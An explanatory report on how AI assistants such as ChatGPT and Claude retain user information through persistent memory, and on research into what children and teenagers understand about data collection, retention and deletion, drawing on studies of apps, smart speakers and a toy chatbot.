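# What children understand about AI assistants' memory, and how retention should be disclosed to them

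## How an AI assistant remembers a user

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Early versions treated each conversation separately, so users had to explain everything again whenever they opened a new chat. Both products now have persistent memory, which means they carry information from one conversation into later ones. They use it for personalization, which means changing replies to fit the information they have or infer about the user.

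Many users are minors (under 18). Companies and lawmakers often distinguish children, who are under 13, from teenagers, who are 13 to 17. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, for instance, says the company's services are not intended for children under 13 and requires a parent's or guardian's permission for anyone under 18.

Self-disclosure is what a user reveals about themselves to the assistant. Retention is how long the company keeps data, whether or not the assistant ever uses the data in a reply. Retention disclosure is what the company tells the user about what data it keeps, for how long and for what purpose, and how to remove it.

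A teenager deciding what to type relies mostly on a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, which may be wrong. Privacy literacy (knowing how companies collect and use data, and how to protect oneself) should make that model more accurate. A more accurate model should in turn help with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can and will do. Whether this happens with young users is an empirical question. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users often had incomplete ideas of what AI systems remember, how the systems recall it and how it affects the systems' behavior.

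### Why a language model has no memory of its own

An AI assistant is built around a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. So the model can use information about a particular user only if that information is in the context window, the text available to it while it produces a reply. That text includes the latest message, the earlier turns of the same chat and some instructions from the company.

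The model keeps nothing from a reply once it is finished. Within a chat, software maintains continuity by sending the earlier turns to the model again with each new message. A new chat has no earlier turns to send. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in such systems, describes the model's parameters as the most internal place to store information and the context window, which holds these turns, as the most ephemeral. *CALMem* (2026) notes that even a window of two million tokens (words or fragments of words) "provides no memory of yesterday's session."

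Developers keep a user's history outside the model and bring back a little of it at a time, because sending all of it every time would be expensive and unreliable. *CALMem*, which describes one design for a memory system, notes that model providers charge for each token in the context window on every turn. A long enough history will also overflow any finite window, according to *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025). *Agent Memory* (2026) reports that reasoning and recall get significantly worse over long sequences, and *Always-On Agents* warns that a model can fail to retrieve a fact even when it is in the window.

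### Storing, selecting and inserting

Software gives an assistant memory by storing text from or about past conversations. When the user writes something new, the software selects the stored pieces that look relevant and inserts them into the context window alongside the new message.

*CALMem*, for example, converts past conversation into vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. This lets the software search by meaning as well as by matching words. It also keeps a separate set of facts that the assistant can write and edit. How much it inserts depends on how much room is left in the context window. If a student asks for a study plan, the software might find an old note about a math test on Friday. The model receives the note as text, much as if the student had just typed it, and writes a plan that includes the test, so it seems to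 the student that the assistant remembered.

An assistant can lose information when it selects what to recall from past conversations. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* describes the trade-off: retrieving whole sessions tends to miss fine details, retrieving single turns loses the surrounding context, and summaries may drop a minor remark that turns out to matter many sessions later. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. So a teenager who asks an assistant "do you remember what I told you?" and gets a blank reply has learned very little about what the company still holds.

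An assistant's memory can also contain things the user never asked it to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT memory entries for wording that amounted to a command to remember, and found none behind 96% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) traced 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates to direct user commands. The first study's method would miss an unusually phrased request, but the similar results make it unlikely that users request most entries. Neither figure is specific to minors. Memory can also contain inferred data, as opposed to facts the user gave. Xu and colleagues note that language models can work out personal attributes that people never stated.

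Memory reached the main assistants within about two years. OpenAI began a small test on February 13, 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024), and opened the feature to free users that September. This first version stored separate notes about the user, either at the user's request or on its own. In April 2025 the company added chat-history memory, which uses past conversations to personalize responses without a fixed list of notes. Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. OpenAI launched a redesign of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, according to the technology news site Thurrott. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that learns from many conversations and keeps rewriting a synthesis of them, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later becomes a note about a past trip.

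### Where one sentence can persist

A sentence typed into ChatGPT can end up in at least seven places. The table is based on OpenAI's current help pages and policies. The settings a user sees depend on their plan and region.

| Place | Who can see it | What it is for | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | The user; authorized OpenAI staff and contractors, for limited reasons | Reopening the conversation; raw material for memory | Deleting the chat |
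| Saved memory | The user, in settings | Personalizing later replies | Deleting the memory itself; deleting the chat is not enough |
| Chat-history memory | The user, in part, through the sources listed under some replies | Personalizing later replies | Turning off "Reference chat history"; deleting the chats behind it |
| Memory summary | The user, in settings | Reviewing and correcting what ChatGPT may use | Deleting the item, or choosing "Delete and turn off memory" |
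| Files and connected apps | The user, in the file library or the app | Material for replies | Deleting the file; disconnecting an app only stops future access |
| Safety records | Trained reviewers, when a system flags a conversation | Enforcing rules; more careful replies in high-risk situations | No user control that OpenAI names; some records expire |
| Training data | Authorized staff and contractors | Improving later models | Opting out, for new conversations only |

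OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may leave out details ChatGPT can still use, but users can easily mistake it for a complete list. The sources listed under a reply also may not show everything that shaped the reply.

OpenAI says authorized personnel and service providers may view user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent who links accounts with a teenager cannot read the teenager's chats but may get an alert about a serious safety concern. OpenAI's privacy policy also lets the company share personal data with government authorities in some circumstances and pass it to a successor in a sale or bankruptcy.

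Automated tools scan conversations for possible violations of OpenAI's rules, and trained personnel assess flagged conversations along with the surrounding context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also introduced "safety summaries," short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others, which ChatGPT can draw on in a later chat. OpenAI says that these are not meant as personalization or long-term memory. But they carry information from one conversation into another, so they are persistent memory in the plain sense, and turning memory off does not disable them. There is a serious case for this exception, since in OpenAI's internal tests across multiple conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on the model that was then ChatGPT's default.

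The setting that allows training, "Improve the model for everyone," is separate from memory and is on by default for personal accounts. Turning it off neither deletes nor hides saved chats, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets, but that opting out applies only to new conversations.

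### Three meanings of "forgotten"

Someone who says that an assistant has forgotten a sentence could be making any of three claims:

- the assistant will not mention it
- the assistant cannot use it
- the company no longer has it

If the company has kept no copy of what a user said, the assistant cannot retrieve it and will not bring it up except by a lucky guess. But an assistant can leave out a fact that is still in its memory, and a company can keep a transcript for years without the assistant ever using it in a reply.

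ChatGPT's controls affect these claims differently. "Don't mention this again," an option in the memory summary, concerns only the first claim, and weakly, because OpenAI says that it "reduces future references" and does not delete the source. Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from using it, with the safety exception above. Only deletion affects what the company has, and it is subject to delays and exceptions. Claude separates two of the claims more openly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a user who switches memory off can either pause it, which keeps the entries but stops their use, or reset it, which permanently deletes them.

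The difference between what an assistant will bring up and what remains stored matters for retention disclosure because children can confuse the two. "I won't bring that up again" accurately describes what the assistant will do, but a 12-year-old could easily hear it as a promise that the words are gone, even though they may still be stored.

### A 14-year-old deletes a chat

Suppose a 14-year-old uses ChatGPT with memory and model training switched on, the usual defaults for a teenager's account linked to a parent's. One evening she writes that she gets panic attacks before math tests and asks how to calm down. The next day she regrets it and deletes the chat.

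When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from her account view immediately, and neither she nor OpenAI's support team can restore it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company permanently deletes the chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from her account, or has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. The first exception could apply if she allows OpenAI to train on her chats.

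A saved memory is the information most likely to remain after a chat is deleted. If the system saved a note such as "gets panic attacks before math tests," that note is stored separately from the chat and isn't deleted with it. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Its current help page, however, warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Anthropic's default is stricter, as Claude does not store health topics in memory unless the user turns that on. But deleting a conversation with Claude also leaves the memory entries from it in place.

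If a student deletes a ChatGPT chat about her panic attacks, related information may remain elsewhere. Her memory summary may have a line about test anxiety, and OpenAI lists the summary as a separate place to delete information from. She may also have mentioned the attacks in an earlier chat. If she uploaded a page from her journal and it was saved to her file library, deleting the chat does not delete the page. ChatGPT can still access an email she sent to the school counselor as long as her Gmail is connected. OpenAI does not list panic attacks alone among the dangers for which it writes safety summaries. If she had also written about hurting herself, such a summary could exist. OpenAI says it keeps these summaries "for a limited time" but does not give a number of days.

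Suppose she now switches memory off as well. Her past chats stay in her history, because the switch only controls how ChatGPT uses them. If she turns memory on again in the spring, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still there. It could not relearn about the panic attacks from the chat she deleted, but it could from the older one she forgot about. OpenAI's wording covers any chat that remains in the history, which seems to include chats from the months when memory was off. By contrast, conversations held while Claude's memory is paused do not enter its memory later.

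On accounts with the older controls, turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history," but OpenAI cautions that turning off saved memory doesn't delete anything ChatGPT has already remembered. To clear the sentence from everywhere she can reach, she would have to delete the saved memory, the line in the summary, and every file and regular or archived chat that mentions the attacks, then disconnect the app that contains the email.

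A temporary chat would have spared her most of this, because such chats stay out of the history, do not create memories and are not used to train models. But she would have had to choose one before typing. Xu and colleagues point out that a user who realizes only afterward that something was sensitive can no longer use the temporary mode to protect it. Their participants were all American adults who had at some point wanted an AI to forget something they had told it.

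OpenAI's documentation uses a 30-day limit for several different things. A deleted chat is due to be permanently deleted within 30 days. After a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep logs of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. When a user turns off "Reference chat history," the company schedules what ChatGPT had remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In the first three cases, the 30 days start only when the user deletes something or turns off the setting. On a personal account, a chat that nobody deletes has no expiry date, even if it is archived. A teenager who has heard that "ChatGPT deletes everything after 30 days" is therefore mistaken, although the 30-day figure does appear in OpenAI's rules.

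The legal exception has had practical effects. In the lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI, a court order affected chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI published answers for worried customers. The privacy policy lists other reasons for keeping data longer, such as when an account is banned for breaking the usage rules. When a user asks OpenAI to erase personal data, the company keeps a record of the request so it can later verify that it complied.

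## How children understand data collection and its persistence

Generally, games, video sites, social media and school apps collect data about children long before those children use an AI assistant. Most research on what minors know about data concerns these products.

Understanding data collection involves at least three beliefs: that a company collects data, that it keeps the data, and that it may use the data later. A child playing a football game on a phone may know that the game records her location but assume that the record vanishes when she closes the game. Or she may know that the company keeps the record but not expect it to use her location next month to choose an advertisement. Researchers often combine these beliefs into one question, whether children understand how companies use their data, so a "no" doesn't show which belief is missing. For an assistant with persistent memory,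 the beliefs about keeping and later use matter most, since a user almost certainly knows that she has typed something into it.

### Data given, data traces and inferred data

In *Children's data and privacy online*, Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri (2018) reviewed existing research for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. They sort data by how others obtain them. Data given are what a person hands over, such as a name typed into a form. Data traces are records of a person's activity, such as which videos they watched to the end. Inferred data are conclusions that people or algorithms draw from the other two types, such as a guess at the person's age.

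Livingstone and colleagues also sort privacy by who the child is dealing with. Interpersonal privacy concerns the people a child knows or meets online, institutional privacy concerns bodies such as schools and health services, and commercial privacy concerns businesses. They concluded from the available evidence that children are least able to understand and manage commercial privacy on their own.

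Children probably understand the data they give best, the traces they leave less well, and inferred data least, because a child who gives data has to do something and can remember doing it. Traces accumulate while she is busy with something else. A company makes inferences on its own computers, perhaps weeks later, and they can be about something she never mentioned.

The best recent material for checking this comes from Children's Data Lives, a project in which the research agency Revealing Reality visits about 30 children for the ICO each year. Revealing Reality's *CDL Year 3 Report* draws on interviews filmed between October 2025 and January 2026 in the homes of 30 children aged 8 to 17 across the UK. Nineteen of them were in their third year of the project. The researchers also examined the children's apps to see what data each one collected and where it went. The ICO released its new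 research on August 19, 2026, according to MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026). A copy in circulation still has "second draft" at the top of some pages, so the final wording may differ in places.

When a football referee game on his phone asked for his consent to share personal data, Theo, 8, pressed the button. "It's just to get it away," he said. He thought "consent" probably meant "close." Revealing Reality found that his tap allowed the game to share data, which could include his precise location, with 141 vendors and 71 advertising partners. Bryanna, 14, didn't know about the 305 advertising partners of her block puzzle game either. The game never asked for her name, age or email address, and a child who hasn't filled in a form has little reason to think she has shared any data.

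Shiv, aged 12, shows the difference between data given and data traces within one activity. He earned points toward currency for the online game Roblox by running searches that Microsoft suggested, including searches for "top rated mattresses" and his credit score. When he considered what this meant for his data, he thought of the one prompt that had asked for his own choice, a film he would like to see. Microsoft "might just take that data," he said, but it was "not really big data to me." He saw few other implications, although he ran searches in the same account every day.

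Inferred data fit the expected pattern less well. Most of the children who used social media knew that their feeds reflected what they had liked, shared or watched to the end. Veronica, 12, explained that if she kept watching people dance, more dancing would appear in her feed over time. Sean, 17, compared the car videos in his own feed with the haircuts in the feed of a friend who is a barber. These children described inference fairly well but did not recognize the data sharing behind a simple puzzle game. The type of data may therefore matter less than whether children see the result. They see the effects of inference in their feeds, but they may never see a guess about their age or family income.

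Children have a shallow understanding even of their feeds. Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives* (2025) reports that in the project's second year, which also covered 30 children aged 8 to 17, children rarely thought about how personalization worked and did not link their feeds to the agreements they had accepted when they signed up.

### What changes with age

Children become more aware of privacy as they get older, but Livingstone and colleagues found that even the oldest struggle to understand the full complexity of where internet data go. They also say that there is not enough evidence on child development and privacy, and that most research has focused on teenagers. Any division into age bands is therefore approximate, and the youngest band has the least evidence behind it.

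**Under 8.** *Children's and Parents' Perceptions of Online Commercial Data Practices* (Desimpelaere, Hudders and Van de Sompel, 2020) summarizes two earlier studies. In focus groups with 6- to 10-year-olds, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019, children could identify a risk such as oversharing but often struggled to understand online tracking. In a 2017 study by Kumar and colleagues of children aged 5 to 11, most relied on their parents to manage privacy and did not think of taking extra measures such as giving false information. Asking a parent is sensible when a website requests a home address, but it doesn't help with tracking, because nothing prompts the child to ask.

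Part of the difficulty may lie in theory of mind, the understanding that other people's thoughts can differ from one's own. To work out why a company wants data, a child has to imagine strangers who know things about her and have their own aims. From about the age of 8, children develop a more complex theory of mind and a better understanding of buying and selling.

In January 2018, Desimpelaere and colleagues interviewed nine children aged 8 to 11, seven boys and two girls, along with ten parents, nearly all at one primary school in Flanders, Belgium. Each child watched a video in which another child had to sign up to a website, looked at a picture of a cookie banner (the notice asking permission to store small tracking files), and answered questions about both. The child then watched a second video that explained cookies and personalized advertising in simple terms. Finally, the child sorted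 different kinds of personal data into piles according to how willing they would be to disclose them.

All nine children would give a company their first name, gender, city, favorite color and favorite TV show. Three would accept a cookie banner without asking a parent. To protect themselves, one boy would abandon a game that asked for personal details and look for another, and some children lied. But they used these tactics mainly against malicious individuals, and they lacked general knowledge of how companies collect data, both openly through forms and silently through tracking. The sorting came after the explanation, so never having heard of cookies can't entirely explain the children's willingness to share.

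One of the boys, 11-year-old Devlin, dealt with cookie banners by clicking outside them, "and then it goes away." Theo pressed "consent", also just to get rid of the banner. On a service that tracks users only after they consent, Theo's click would share a great deal of data, while Devlin's would share none.

Older children can often name a company as a possible recipient of their data, but they tend to picture it as a group of people looking at things. Amy, an 11-year-old in the third year of Children's Data Lives, thought the makers of her homework platform might see what she entered. But with so many schools using it, she reasoned, "I don't think they pay attention to every single student." She thought the company might notice if someone did exceptionally well and tell the school, so that the pupil got some recognition. Her reasoning fits a small staff reading homework themselves, but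 it leaves out software, which can process every pupil's record without anyone paying attention. Farah, also 11, believed that only her family and teachers could see her school record.

These children attributed generous motives to companies. In Amy's account, the company hands out praise, and Shiv suggested that Microsoft, being rich, might want to "give back to the community." Desimpelaere and colleagues cite earlier research in which even 12-year-olds did not yet have an adult-like understanding of advertisers' intention to sell and persuade.

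**From 13 to 17.** Teenagers understand more about what platforms do with their behavior, at least when the effect is visible. Frankie, 14, said while scrolling through TikTok's shop, "It's obviously showing me stuff that I've bought before, like sweets." Her remark reflects all three beliefs, since she had worked out that the company recorded her purchases, kept the record and used it again to sell her something. Nothing in the interview suggests she learned this from a privacy notice.

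Outside such cases, gaps in children's understanding persist. Erin, 16, found a Google Classroom setting for limiting information such as her web activity and search history, but could not see what it was for, since she used the service only for schoolwork. Dina, 17, had been tracking her food and exercise in an app for some time when she went through its privacy policy during the interview and learned that it could transfer her data to the United States. Age did not help much with AI tools either. Revealing Reality found that no child in the sample could say precisely how these tools collect and use information.

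Much of what teenagers learn about privacy has to do with other teenagers. In the project's first year, children became more aware of what was cool or embarrassing as they grew up, which sometimes made them more careful. The second-year report describes older children who regarded oversharing as "cringe," and others who made information private after falling out with a friend. A 15-year-old may therefore be very good at controlling which classmates see a photo but know little more than a 10-year-old about what the platform does with it.

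There is no obvious age at which people stop having trouble understanding data collection. Livingstone and colleagues suggest that the complexities of data processing and data markets are beyond most adults. In the ICO's *Children's Code Impact Research* (2023), only 34% of parents said they knew a lot about data protection.

### Whether children think data last

Researchers have studied what children know about data collection far more than what they know about retention. Most of the evidence on retention comes from incidental findings in studies of other questions.

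Many of the children in the third-year study had typed a false date of birth to get into an app, and many no longer knew what they had entered. They could look it up in three steps on Instagram and Snapchat, but the researchers found that TikTok users had to request a copy of their data and open a compressed file. On a phone, the researchers scrolled through 40 pages of it to find the date. So a company can still hold and use a date that the child has forgotten. Revealing Reality links false ages to the unsuitable advertisements that some children saw, such as betting offers shown to a 16-year-old on TikTok. A child who claims to be older to pass an age check probably thinks the false date has no use after that.

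The same study has evidence that children can understand a lasting record. Mason, 15, attended a school that logged behavior points in an app. He knew that he had 356 points, that he needed 600 to go to the prom, and that the school was planning a shop where pupils could spend them. He understood that a teacher's judgment could count months later for a purpose unrelated to the lesson, presumably because the app showed him the running total and the school told him what it was for. If so, some children may lack information about particular companies more than they lack the concept of a permanent record, and information is easier to supply. The example of one articulate 15-year-old can't settle this, and it isn't evidence of what a 7-year-old would understand.

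Deletion is harder to interpret, because a child can delete things competently for years, always with other people in mind, and never have to form a view on what the company keeps. Liam, 10, deleted the videos that showed him and his friends before he made an account public. This was a sound way to keep strangers from watching them, but it is not known whether he thought the company still had copies.

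Very few studies directly test whether children believe that online data are permanent. Andrews, Walker and Kees (2020) come closest. According to Desimpelaere and colleagues, their measure of children's online safety beliefs included how far a child believed that online data go away when one leaves the internet. Children who said that their parents restricted what they could watch on YouTube had more accurate safety beliefs. This is a correlation, and parents who set such rules may also talk more about the internet, or have older or more cautious children. The belief is also ambiguous. A child who thinks that her data "go away" may mean that they leave her screen, that other people can no longer see them, or that the company has erased them. Only the last is a belief about retention. Studies in which children are asked what remains after they delete something are even harder to find.

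Later use for a different purpose gets a little more attention, mainly because advertising is such a common example. This is difficult for children because the first purpose is usually genuine. Mason also played Landlord, a game in which players buy and sell real places, and some of its features need the player's location. Its privacy policy gives that reason and a second one, offering the player "special deals, sales, and bargains." A player who understands that the features need his location has a true explanation that seems complete, so he has no reason to look for another.

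### Why strangers worry children more than companies

The children in the Belgian interviews were protecting themselves from bad people, and other studies have found similar concerns. Desimpelaere and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brooks and Moeller in which 9- to 11-year-olds mostly connected privacy with strangers misusing their personal data. They also cite a European survey in which 9- to 16-year-olds described online risks in their own words. Most of the answers concerned sexual or violent content, and the children mentioned tracking less often.

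It is much easier to imagine what a stranger might do to a child than what happens to her because 305 companies know where she plays a puzzle game. Researchers have trouble with this too, and Livingstone and colleagues call for more work on whether privacy risks lead to harm, especially in the long term. When Dina read that her fitness app could send her data abroad, she thought of a danger she already knew: "if someone gets your data, they can steal your identity." She guessed that she felt "fine" about the transfer itself, though she was also a bit shocked because she had not known about it.

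Parents pass on their own views of which dangers matter most. Those in the third-year study worried about strangers in Roblox and Fortnite, bad tempers and too much screen time. They saw simple offline games as harmless, although many of these shared data with hundreds of firms. In the ICO's *One click too many* (2026), 88% of parents said that children should start learning about online privacy between the ages of 4 and 11. But the ICO (2026) also found that 21% had never discussed it with their children, whereas 90% had talked about screen time in the past month. Parents may also not know what to say. The parents Desimpelaere and colleagues interviewed mostly set restrictions and did not know what they could do about silent data collection.

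The ICO (2024) reported from the first year of Children's Data Lives that young people generally trust "big companies" and do not know how companies collect and use their data. Many had nothing to offer in exchange except their data, and they had to share it to stay in touch with friends. Distrust is of little use to a child in this position, because if she stops giving data to the app her whole class uses, she loses contact with her classmates there. Children and parents also trusted school software, assuming that anything the school had chosen was appropriate.

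Parents are among the people children guard against. Research Live's *ICO finds growing gap between parental confidence and reality of children online* reports that in the ICO's 2026 survey of 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, 91% of parents said they used monitoring controls or tools, and 41% of children had tried to avoid them. A parent who reads a child's message may mention it, while companies read far more without ever telling the child.

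When asked about privacy, children name danger from strangers, but their behavior reflects that concern only loosely. In the same survey, 36% said they talk or play with people they know only online or do not know at all. Theo had 1,000 friends on Roblox, most of whom he had never met.

It is debatable how much of this is misunderstanding. The first-year findings were that children often struggle to understand how companies use their data, and tend not to care even when they do understand. A child who cares more about a bully than about an advertising network is not necessarily mistaken. But to choose sensibly between a game and her privacy, a child needs some idea of what she is giving up. Frankie's continued shopping might be evidence of her preferences, but Theo's tap on "consent" is no evidence of his, because he did not know that he was giving up anything.

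### Interviews and tests of knowledge

Nearly all the findings above come from interviews and focus groups, which are good for finding mistakes researchers would not have anticipated. A multiple-choice test on the word "consent" would probably not have offered "close" as an answer. In the second-year study, children knew terms such as "cookies" and "privacy policy" but rarely understood them, so a survey that asked only whether they had heard of cookies would have made them look well informed.

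A sample of nine children from around one Belgian school cannot show how common a belief is, and neither can a sample of 30 whom the researchers picked for variety. Interviews also depend on how well a child can put things into words. A child, particularly at the age of 8, may understand something without being able to explain it, but reports of such studies often present an inability to explain as a lack of understanding. Asking questions can also create the concern that the researcher wants to measure. In the ICO's 2023 focus groups, neither children nor parents tended to think about protecting their data until the moderators introduced the idea.

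Children don't always give accurate accounts of themselves, either. Jack, 9, told the Year 3 interviewers that he had never used AI and could not remember seeing advertisements in his games. His mother had found him talking to a flirtatious chatbot that she believed came from an advertisement in a free game. When the researchers asked a group of 15- and 16-year-old boys about software for getting around age checks, the boys laughed, covered their faces and avoided the subject.

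Objective tests, which score answers as right or wrong, would solve some of these problems. They can be given to thousands of children and allow a fair comparison between 9-year-olds and 15-year-olds. They are also safer than asking children to rate their own knowledge, since Desimpelaere and colleagues cite research in which children sometimes overestimated how well they understood marketing. But guessing inflates the scores, and a badly worded item can repeat the confusion over what it means for data to "go away." The ICO's large survey does not appear to provide such a test, since its published results mostly concern behavior and feelings. For instance, children who discussed privacy with their parents every week were more likely to feel that privacy settings kept them safe. They may have understood the settings better, or the conversations may have reassured them.

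Children's Data Lives provides a partly objective test by comparing what a child believes with what the researchers found in the app. Theo's answer is informative because it can be compared with the count of 141 vendors. The same method would work for retention. A researcher could ask a child to delete a video and then say whether her friends can still see it, whether the company still has it, and whether the company could use it next month to decide what to show her. Checking the three answers against the company's stated policy would easily distinguish a child who got only the first one right from a child who got none right.

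## What children think an assistant remembers

Smart speakers, talking toys and chatbots can reveal through their answers that they have stored something. If a speaker greets a girl by name, it must have stored her name, but a puzzle game that shares her location with advertisers gives her no such clue. Talking devices therefore give children more evidence about storage than most apps do. However, because these devices talk like people, children may mistakenly think they also remember like people.

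### Secrets and smart speakers in Scotland

Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, surveyed 166 pupils at two Scottish primary schools in 2022 and interviewed 28 children in small groups. They asked about conversational assistants, mainly Amazon's Alexa. Both schools were in fairly well-off areas, and 92% of the pupils had a smart speaker at home. Everyone who filled in the questionnaire was between 8 and 11, and only two interviewees were younger than 8, so it matters little that the preprint gives the age range as 6 to 11 and the published version as 5 to 12.

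When asked what Alexa is, 82% of the children chose artificial intelligence and 1% chose human. But 28% said it has feelings, another 37% said "maybe," and half were unsure whether it could feel offended. Most (79%) called it smart, and 29% believed it could think for itself.

Children's beliefs about an assistant's feelings can imply beliefs about its memory. Some of the interviewed children thought it wise to be polite to Alexa in case it punished them, and one boy imagined it cutting off the power that night. He may have been joking, but the delayed punishment he imagined would require Alexa to remember the insult.

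Most children (82%) said they did not tell Alexa secrets. More would be upset if strangers could listen to everything they had said to it (71%) than if people in their own home could (34%). In the interviews, however, most children also disliked the idea of family members listening, especially brothers and sisters who might make fun of them. Andries and Robertson (2023) wrote in *Project update* that most of the children did not realize that people at home and company staff can review what they say to the speaker. The prospect often horrified them. None of the interviewees knew that outside companies offering services through the speaker might also have their data.

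Children who kept secrets from Alexa often expected it to gossip. Two boys thought their words could travel "throughout the Alexa Amazon network," so that another user who asked for a secret might hear theirs. Another group suspected Alexa and Siri of working together. One girl trusted Alexa not to gossip, saying, "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not." Neither she nor the two boys mentioned an employee reading a stored record. One questionnaire respondent came closer to that idea, writing that a switched-off Alexa listens and "tells the company that it works for."

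The boys' worry makes more sense given an earlier German study by Festerling and Siraj, which Andries and Robertson summarize. The 27 children in that study, aged 6 to 10, thought that people have the right to stay silent, whereas assistants exist to respond to whatever users ask. An assistant that had to answer everyone would be bad at keeping secrets.

Andries and Robertson also asked children directly, "Do you think Alexa remembers you?" Their written findings give no percentages for the answers, though some interviewees said their speakers remembered their names or tastes. The wording is ambiguous. A child could say yes because the speaker recognizes her voice, without having any view on whether Amazon keeps what she says. They asked this to find out whether children minded a device identifying them over time, which is closer to recognition than to retention.

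### What children can observe

In *How do children acquire knowledge about voice assistants?*, Szczuka, Strathmann and colleagues (2022) followed 20 children in 16 families and found that they knew more about how voice assistants process data than about how the assistants store it or who can access it. The researchers attribute this to children drawing conclusions from behavior they can observe. A child who asks for a song and hears it learns something about processing, but she sees and hears nothing if the assistant stores a recording of her request.

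Explanations from parents improved the children's understanding of processing but not of storage. Parents may not know much about storage themselves, and it is harder to teach a child about something that neither parent nor child can point to. The researchers concluded that the systems need to explain how they work.

Szczuka and colleagues also found that children who knew more about storage were less willing to trust the assistant with a secret. Few other findings connect knowledge of retention specifically with what a child would reveal, but this one is a correlation from a sample of only 20 children. Older children might both know more about storage and have other reasons for keeping secrets. In the Scottish survey, 8- and 9-year-olds were more likely than older pupils to tell Alexa secrets.

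Internet-connected toys show that a child can learn little about what a device records if it never refers to its recordings. In a 2017 study by McReynolds and colleagues, described by Andries and Robertson, nine parent-child pairs, with children aged 6 to 10, talked about toys such as Hello Barbie. The families mostly didn't know that the toys recorded what the children said, or that parents could access the recordings. Hello Barbie's replies came from a set of more than 8,000 prerecorded lines, so a conversation with it would have sounded much the same whether or not anyone kept recordings of the child.

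Persistent memory lets children see some of what an assistant stores. If a chatbot asks how Friday's math test went, a child can work out that it kept her earlier remark about the test. But she learns only about the information it brings up. A child who reasons from observation will tend to assume that anything the assistant doesn't mention is gone, which is wrong for most of what the company holds.

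Very young children may assume that the device already knows them. In *Alexa, let me ask you something different*, Oranç and Ruggeri recorded 43 children aged 3 to 10 talking freely to Alexa. Younger children, and those less familiar with voice assistants, were more likely to ask about themselves and their surroundings, such as "What is my sister's name?" In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) let children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 choose whether to get information from a voice assistant or a human. Older children were more likely to prefer the assistant for facts and the human for personal information.

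Children seem to learn that a smart speaker can answer questions about dinosaurs but not about their family. This is correct for a device that answers from general knowledge, but out of date for an assistant with persistent memory, which may well have the name of a child's sister saved in a note.

### Testing a toy's memory

The most detailed recent evidence on what young children expect a chatbot to remember comes from *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha et al., 2026), a study at a summer school in the southeastern United States. In the study, 76 children aged 7 to 9 used a program called ToyTalk. Each child photographed a familiar toy, described its job, personality and rules, and then talked to a version of it that ran on a small language model. The researchers analyzed 2,539 messages from 68 of the children and classed 1,541 as probes, meaning messages that tested or drew out something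 about the toy.

More than half of these children (36 of 68) tested the toy's memory, 141 times in all. Xiao and colleagues counted a question as a memory test only if the toy had already been given the answer, so "What's my name?" counted if the child had introduced herself earlier. One child told the toy, "my name is Isabella your name is Mia," and the next day asked for its name. The toy answered correctly. Another child told a toy what its favorite colors were, talked about other things for a while and then asked what its favorite color was. At least 13 children told the toy something about itself and then tested its memory within the next 20 turns.

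This kind of testing is sensible, and it suggests that many 7- to 9-year-olds treat a machine's memory as an open question. However, the summer school had encouraged it through lessons on AI mistakes and teachers who asked the children to try test questions. Children at home might test less.

Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes in which a toy did not behave as a child expected. In 36 of them, the toy had forgotten something or contradicted its own identity. In one lesson, the program deliberately altered details such as names and numbers in some replies, which may account for a few of these 36 episodes. In 34 of the 36, the child corrected the toy, reminded it, or repeated the missing fact. One child told a toy, "Your name is Will," and later asked for the name to check whether the correction had held.

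These children treated the failure as a lapse that a reminder would fix, as it might with a forgetful friend. ToyTalk built each reply from the saved settings and recent conversation, so a correction made in conversation could be lost as the chat went on. A change to the settings would have applied to every later reply. Across all 58 episodes, only three children changed the settings and returned to test the toy. Changing the settings did not always work, though. One child rewrote a toy's purpose after it denied being a fisherman, and the problem continued.

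ToyTalk also logged the children's conversations with timestamps, along with successive versions of their settings, so the system had a record of a toy's correct name even when the toy got it wrong.

A child who tells a toy something and then checks whether it remembers may conclude that a machine keeps only what people ask it to keep. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, OpenAI's documentation described ChatGPT's memories as details that users had explicitly asked it to remember. In practice, ChatGPT seems to have saved most of them without such a request.

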